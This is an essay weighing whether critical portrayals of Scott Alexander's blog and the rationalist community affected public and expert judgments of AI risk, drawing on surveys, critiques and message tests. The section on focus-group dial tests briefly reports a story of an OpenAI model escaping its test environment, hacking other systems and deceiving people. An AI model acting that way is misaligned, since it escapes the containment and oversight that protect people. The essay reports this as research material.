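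Kevin Roose covered the forecast for the New York Times, focusing on Kokotajlo. He warned readers about the forecasters' ties to effective altruism. He also cited a critic, Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast wasn't grounded in scientific evidence.

Other critics examined the model behind the dates. They objected in particular to a growth curve that, they said, gave an early date for superhuman programmers almost regardless of the inputs. This is a serious charge, because it would mean that the data give the forecast little support. Alexander's opinions on race have no bearing on whether the charge is correct.

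In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the forecast. Douthat, a reader of Alexander's blog, had interviewed Kokotajlo about it.

The test is weaker than it looks because Alexander was a secondary figure, and a reporter could leave out his past for that reason alone. Kokotajlo, whose prose Alexander had polished, made a better story because he had left OpenAI when he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. Coverage of a forecast that Alexander had led would be a stronger test.

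### What AI safety leaves out

Meanwhile, the argument about eugenics had become part of a larger dispute between AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and AI safety researchers, who mostly study what more capable systems might do. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists each side's complaints about the other. Some ethics researchers say the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

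The two adjectives need different evidence. If AI safety researchers held racist views, that would be a reason not to let them decide alone how AI should treat everyone else. The views would undermine the researchers' intellectual legitimacy only if they had affected the research, and a critic would have to find where they had done so.

Other complaints in the same dispute don't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. One is that members of an elite worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them. Another, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the "distraction argument", is that work on unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, and keeps postponing justice for them. This would be a good objection if the disasters were very unlikely and the two kinds of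 work competed. *Mind the Gap!* suggests that they often don't, since ethicists who want transparent systems and safety researchers who study a model's inner workings both have the problem that nobody can see why a model does what it does.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also describe AI ethics and AI safety researchers by the problems they work on. They found that ethics researchers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers tried to anticipate the effects of future capabilities. They recommend that the two groups work together on shared problems.

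In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), written with Serena Oduro, Silva made the most ambitious use so far of the argument about eugenics. Silva starts from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity as a whole. Silva thinks the term "AI safety" does the same. People call it a safety risk when a model might help someone build a biological weapon, but they call it bias when a model discriminates against Black people. Citing Gebru and Torres, Silva attributes this difference to the movement's intellectual roots, but does not include Alexander in the account of those roots.

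Silva then tried to measure the omission. She used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics. About 78% of the ethics papers discussed direct harm to society, but only 11% of the safety papers did. Silva counted 2,182 papers on safety in all. Eight of them brought up race, and not one named Black or African-diaspora communities.

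Part of this follows from Silva's definitions. The language models had to put each paper in a single category. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on problems such as misuse and loss of control. A paper about a model that discriminates against Black users would therefore count as ethics even if its authors considered it safety work. Silva acknowledges this and calls the definitions her main design decision. She would also say that companies and governments use the same definitions, and that this is what she objects to. A second result is less vulnerable to this problem. Of 254 papers about race in the whole collection, only three described racial harm in the language of safety, so researchers who study the subject rarely use that language either.

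The figures are less useful for explaining why AI safety researchers neglect race. About 45% of the papers on race appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences, where they made up roughly one in 600 papers. Computer scientists outside AI safety evidently neglect the subject too, and most of them have no connection with the Extropians. A simpler explanation is that people who fear extinction put it first. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct the other issues "cease to even matter", and Geoffrey Hinton as calling being replaced by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias. Even if this is a terrible way to set priorities, it doesn't follow that either man got it from a eugenicist.

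The works also differ in how much room they give Alexander:

| Work | Alexander or his blog | Main argument or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | On a list of influential rationalists | AGI grew out of eugenics, and nobody can test a machine with no fixed purpose |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2024 | No part in the student's route into AI safety | How the community recruits, funds and publishes |
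| Marantz, 2024 | A "microcelebrity" whose posts people discuss | The Bay Area's AI doomers and their opponents |
| Truthdig, 2025 | Absent | Nobody could control a superintelligence, so nobody should build one |
| Brennan | Absent | The dispute is about how soon dangerous AI will arrive |
| Arc | Source of a joke about Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
| Silva, 2026 | Absent from the history of AI safety | Safety research ignores racial harm |

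## Whether the portrayals changed judgments of AI risk

Alexander barely appears in most published criticism of AI safety. His reputation could still have done damage, because an official who had read the Times article might discount a rationalist's warning without ever writing down the reason. For this to count as reputational spillover, meaning that the reputation of the blog or its community changed how somebody judged AI risk, four things must be true of the same person:

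1. They came across a hostile portrayal of the blog.
2. They connected the blog with the people who warn about AI.
3. They trusted those people less as a result.
4. They would otherwise have judged the risk differently.

Each of these conditions can be fairly common even if few people meet all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of officials saw a hostile portrayal, half of those made the connection, half of those lost trust, and a quarter of those would otherwise have taken the risk more seriously. The portrayals would then have changed the judgment of about one official in 160. If 80% had seen one, the figure would be one in 20.

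Critics' own writing can't show whether the last condition is met. An essayist who attacks the blog and scoffs at AI risk in the same piece has plainly connected the two, but she could have done so for several reasons. She may have turned against the warnings because the blog disgusted her. She may have already found the warnings silly and looked for other faults in the people making them. Or she may dislike anything that comes out of Silicon Valley. The blog's reputation affected her view of AI risk only in the first case.

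David Thorstad wrote the longest case against Alexander on race. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites him for a separate argument that talk of extinction lets companies and politicians avoid dealing with the harm AI does now. As summarised there, the argument has nothing to do with Alexander. Émile Torres criticises the rationalists more harshly than Thorstad does, but still thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

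### How many people had heard of the blog

No survey seems to have asked the public, AI researchers or officials whether they had heard of Slate Star Codex. The closest surveys are about effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to that movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1–2% gave an answer that suggested real knowledge. About as many people recognised Nick Bostrom's name as recognised an invented one.

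The blog is probably less well known than the movement. Suppose, generously, that 1% of adults had read something hostile about the blog and that half of them changed their view of AI risk as a result. National opinion would move by half a percentage point. A random sample of 5,600 has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the effect would be too small for an ordinary poll to detect, and polls can't rule it out. But an effect that small would also explain little about public opinion.

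Effective altruism is probably better known in some small groups than in the country as a whole. *Pulse 2024*, the previous wave of the same survey, mentions work suggesting that awareness could average more than 10% at elite American universities. It also predicts awareness well above the national figure among young people in Silicon Valley. AI laboratories, newspapers and government offices hire from these groups. If the portrayals changed judgments of AI risk, they probably did so among a few thousand such people, and nobody has surveyed them about it.

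### What people inside the community feared

Some effective altruists thought the blog was harming their movement well before the Times article appeared. In June 2020, within days after Alexander deleted the blog, someone who had worked at several effective altruist organisations and run one posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer argued that engaging with eugenics and white supremacy could lead to terrible outcomes, that Alexander had openly supported both, and that the movement should therefore do everything it could to distance itself from him and his community. The writer was also dismayed that well-known effective altruists, including the philosopher Peter Singer, had taken Alexander's side against the Times.

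Most of the replies disputed what the post said about Alexander. Commenters followed its links and found that it had cut his objection to coercion from the passage on eugenics and basic income. The passage about Charles Murray was about poverty. The post offered only things other people had said on the forums as evidence of white supremacy, with no quotation from Alexander. Another commenter noted that the evidence of harassment by his supporters consisted of five tweets from obscure accounts.

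The poster replied that Alexander's private beliefs didn't matter, given what his forums had tolerated. Some readers took positions in between. One did not think Alexander was racist but wasn't surprised to meet people who did, and thought it reckless of him to use the word "eugenics" for anything he considered harmless. Another had barely heard of the blog and said that a quick check seemed to support the post. A commenter then argued that humanity would disintegrate without eugenics and that Britain would cease to exist without white people, which gave some support to the poster's claim about the people the movement associated with.

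The replies made the stronger case about the quotations. But the poster was right that an insider could find the association repellent, and the poster was reconsidering whether to keep supporting the movement. A former rationalist later gave Alexander's leaked email as a reason for leaving. Neither mentioned changing their mind about AI, and the 2020 argument was entirely about racism. This suggests a different kind of harm. If people leave a movement, or never join, because of its reputation on race, fewer people will work on AI risk and they will be more alike, even if everyone who left still thinks the danger is real.

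Alexander had worried in 2019 that his enemies would use his name against the causes he cared about, and after 2021 other rationalists acted on a similar worry by avoiding reporters. ZMD told Cade Metz that friends had first advised against talking to journalists, but that some of them, on learning which journalist it was, said they objected only to Metz. One commenter on the published interview argued that Metz could do his job only because people kept talking to him. The commenter thought ZMD had given him free coaching in how rationalists reason, which the community had tried to coordinate to prevent.

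The advice may have affected coverage. If Metz heard less from insiders, his readers may have got a less complete account of the case for AI risk because of an old quarrel over a blog they had never heard of. That kind of spillover would not require the first condition. But talking to Metz hadn't obviously helped. Aaronson spent hours with him in 2020 and was unhappy with the result. The boycott was also incomplete, since by 2025 Metz was reporting from the rationalists' own conference centre. Nobody seems to have compared articles by reporters who had access with articles by those who didn't.

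### The reasons people give for doubting the risk

If the portrayals had made many people sceptical, some of them might say so when asked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academics. He emailed 1,090 people, including many authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about a tenth replied. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Field drew the statements from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, presented AI experts with the standard arguments for AI risk and asked what they thought.

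The nine statements include claims that AGI is too far away to worry about (42% agreed), that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37%), and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves (35%). None is about the people who warn of the risk. Forty-three per cent thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

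Gates did the interviews in 2022, a year after the Times article, so the experts had time to hear about the blog. If its reputation had been one of their main reasons for doubt, it should have come up often enough to appear on Field's list. But an expert may be too polite to tell an interviewer who takes AI risk seriously that the people who worry about it seem creepy. And Field's respondents could only rate the statements he gave them.

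Field attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity. Sixty-three per cent of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of the correlation may come from the ten or so AI safety researchers in the sample, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else.

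Unfamiliarity could also hide an effect of reputation. A researcher who has heard that LessWrong is full of cranks and racists might not read it, and then tell a survey that he doesn't know the terms. Field didn't ask why people hadn't read the literature. Most researchers are probably busy with something else, since 58% were equally unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", a term for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. But his data can't rule out an effect of reputation.

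Some objections to AI risk are about the people who warn of it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections and the source of Field's categories, includes a group of "biased objections". One is that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so aren't qualified to judge. Another is "Terminator-aversion", in which scientists treat any mention of AI risk as Hollywood pseudoscience. Both are about expertise and seriousness, as were RationalWiki's complaints about AI safety.

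Members of the public gave similar reasons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A Rethink Priorities survey found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers then put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. A single answer could count under several headings:

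| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The reported themes don't include distrust of the people behind the statement. The closest are occasional remarks such as "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". But the statement names nobody, so respondents had little reason to bring up anyone's character. The researchers also warned that people often don't know why they hold a belief and make up a reason when asked. So someone who turned away from AI safety years ago because of a nasty article might sincerely write "climate change is more urgent".

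People who argue about AI risk at length mostly disagree about how AI will develop. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze statements about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and 2026. They compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and looked for the disagreements underlying each pair. On average, 40% of these disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. However, their scheme has no separate category for distrust of a person, and podcast guests are a selected group who have come to talk about ideas.

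### Doubting a survey because of who paid for it

The clearest case of experts doubting evidence about AI risk because of its source involves effective altruism. In January 2024 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected bias, partly because funders connected with effective altruism had supported AI Impacts. "EA's reputation is deteriorating, and backlash is coming," said Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement.

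Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that she could "probably denounce EA or something" and pointed out that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI risk. Grace was close to Alexander, but Scientific American mentioned neither him nor his blog.

Most of the critics also had objections that did not depend on who funded the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outdo humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who did take part, regretted it because the survey did not include an explanation of how AI was supposed to kill everyone. The funding may have made people read the questions more suspiciously, but it is hard to tell how much it added to these complaints.

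O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the AI Impacts survey's questions and also mention that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. For their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they emailed nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers and got 4,260 usable responses. When they asked what one thing most worried people about AI, 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 5.1% for hype.

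They take the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are happening already. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. Their survey does show that existential risk wasn't most researchers' main concern in 2024, but it contains no evidence that the rationalists' reputation had put them off the subject.

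### Tests of the messenger

An experiment could test directly whether hostile portrayals of a writer change readers' judgments of AI risk. Researchers would give participants the same short warning about AI and randomly vary what they learned about its author. One group would read only the warning, another would also learn that the author was a well-known rationalist blogger, and a third would learn this and read a hostile profile of him. Participants would then rate how far they trusted the author and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Each group would need roughly 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in a yes-or-no answer. Organisations that already poll on AI could easily afford this, but nobody seems to have done it.

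Existing tests are worse at isolating the effect of the messenger. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four readings, including an excerpt by the eminent AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and an ordinary magazine article for comparison. Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best, but no reading clearly changed their minds. The texts differed in argument and tone as well as author, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

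The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026, using dials to record their reactions to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were warning of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three men's warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. The story was much more persuasive, and many participants, most of whom hadn't heard of the incident, were horrified.

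Who gives the warning seems to matter, and its effect seems to vary by audience. But the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, used new groups, and did not assign participants at random. The conservatives' reaction also fits poorly with the theory that distrust spread from portrayals of Slate Star Codex. The blog's critics have mostly been on the left, so if their portrayals were driving distrust, we would expect liberals to be harder to persuade. However, few people in a focus group would connect Musk, Altman and Amodei with Scott Alexander.

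The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general on qualities such as credibility, caution and lack of bias. Researchers who found distrust of people warning about AI would have to account for any general distrust of AI scientists before attributing it to portrayals of Slate Star Codex.

### Other things that could have lowered trust

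The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the strongest rival explanation for any fall in trust. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was a famous effective altruist and was later convicted of fraud. In early 2025, 20% of Americans recognised his name, at least ten times as many as could explain effective altruism. Rethink Priorities found that, among people who clearly knew of the movement, its average rating was 4.4 from those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 from those who had not. In the 2024 wave, all nine people who mentioned FTX when explaining effective altruism disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of those who did.

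These numbers are tiny, and people who follow financial news may differ from others in many ways. Still, some people who disliked effective altruism cited the FTX scandal without prompting, and no similar evidence exists for Slate Star Codex. But this only shows a loss of trust in effective altruism. About half a year after FTX failed, most Americans in the 2023 survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

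The Zizians were a small group that had broken with the Bay Area rationalists. The authorities have linked its members to several deaths, including the killing of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. Some newspaper readers must have first heard of rationalism through this coverage, and the killings are easier to remember than an argument about Charles Murray. Rethink Priorities began a survey only weeks after the agent's death and found no change in awareness of effective altruism, but the survey included no questions about rationalists. The killings' effect on trust, like the blog's, has not been measured.

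Eliezer Yudkowsky's manner may also have put people off. He is certain and gloomy, and in 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres. The little evidence available suggests that this hasn't put off general audiences. In one comparison of news items about AI, his Time article raised awareness of extinction risk by 48%, the same as items from CNN and CNBC, while items from Fox News raised it by only about 30%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard about his book with Nate Soares. Eighty-nine people answered questions both before and after the talk, and those new to the subject became more concerned. There was no comparison group, and people who dislike Yudkowsky probably didn't attend.

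Suspicion of the industry's motives is older and more widespread than any of these scandals. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects examples. One is the theory that Musk talks about danger to help sell his products. They point out that Musk gave $10 million to AI safety research two years before anyone made this accusation. One writer called AI safety a "comic book super-villain level plot" by America's financial elite, which they dismiss as an attack on character.

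A more careful version of this suspicion is that talk of extinction attracts investors by making AI sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. The heads of most of the largest technology companies have also played down the risk, which they would be unlikely to do if talking about it helped attract investors.

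Talk of future dangers doesn't seem to make people less concerned about present ones, despite complaints that it does. Nathalie Huber of the University of Zurich describes experiments by Fabrizio Gilardi, Emma Hoes and others in which people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to the harm AI does now. The experiments don't test whether the warnings divert money or legislators' time. And 36% of the people who rejected the extinction statement said other things mattered more, so competition between causes is a common reason for doubt whether or not the warnings distract anyone.

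Some people may ignore warnings about AI because extinction is hard to think about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see themselves in a story about human extinction. People are more concerned about jobs and mental health. These reasons for ignoring the warnings would apply even if Slate Star Codex had never existed.

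### New messengers

The people who warn about AI have also changed. When Alexander wrote about OpenAI in 2015, a general reader was likely to meet the argument through him, Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Musk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the danger, and he and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, signed the extinction statement. Bengio has since gone through the objections one at a time in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Readers can take him seriously without having heard of the rationalists.

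Opponents have shifted to attacking the commercial motives of those who call for AI regulation. In November 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that the American government should have the power to block risky training of AI systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. This criticism is still aimed at Amodei rather than his argument, but it doesn't depend on any link between Anthropic and Alexander's writing.

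Many eminent people took up the case for worrying about AI in the years after the worst portrayals, which counts against a large damaging effect. A small or temporary one is still possible, because concern might have spread faster without the quarrels, and AI improved so quickly after 2022 that its progress could have outweighed almost any other influence. The portrayals probably had their best chance to do harm between 2016 and 2022, when critics of the rationalists were already active and few famous scientists were arguing that AI was a serious risk. Hardly anybody was measuring attitudes to AI risk and its advocates then, so the evidence for those years may never exist.

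### When reputation is a fair reason for doubt

If someone lowered their estimate of AI risk after reading about Alexander, whether that was a mistake depends on what they had based the estimate on.

Readers who had been taking Scott Alexander's word on AI risk had some reason to adjust their estimates. For example, a reader might think there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and then hear a forecaster predict one. If the forecaster would make that prediction 80% of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the reader should raise the estimate to about 17%. If the reader then learns that the forecaster is excitable and would make a false prediction 60% of the time when no catastrophe was coming, the estimate should fall to about 6.6%. If the forecaster would predict a catastrophe whatever the facts, the estimate should return to 5%.

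The reader should not go below 5%, though, because discrediting a witness only returns the question to where it was before he spoke. Someone who concludes that AI is safe because the people worried about it are unpleasant is treating the loss of one reason to worry as evidence of safety.

The discredit also has to concern something relevant to judging AI risk. Comments under Alexander's posts reveal almost nothing about whether he can judge a forecast. His own writing on race could reveal more if it showed a habit of mind. He put a lot of trust in Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates although he knew of serious problems with the data, and a critic could reasonably ask whether he is drawn to shocking conclusions in general, including about AI. But one example is weak evidence of a habit. His early and correct review of the evidence on face masks counts against it, and a fair critic would consider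 his mistakes and successes together.

The leaked email shows Scott Alexander withholding an opinion he thought would hurt him, which is a reason to wonder what else he leaves out. That reason is weaker for AI, because he has publicly expressed strange and unpopular views on it for more than a decade.

An author's reputation matters much less when readers can check the argument themselves. Anyone can check the reasoning in Alexander's story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, and it would be just as sound if a bigot had written it. *AI Risk Skepticism* makes a similar point about majorities, noting that if every mathematician believed that two and two made five, they would all be wrong. That example is a little too easy, because most people can add. Few can judge whether the hard takeoff that Alexander's story assumes is likely, so the majority view among experts is evidence on that question, and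 the reliability of whoever summarises it matters too.

Most writing about AI risk mixes reasoning that a reader can follow with claims the reader has to trust, about the state of the technology and the strength of the objections the author chose not to mention. A reader who distrusts Alexander can sensibly look elsewhere for information on both, and Hinton, Bengio and their scientific opponents have all published plenty. Similar caution applies to the research on scepticism, because one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. That is a good reason to check their reasoning about the critics with some care, but not to skip it.
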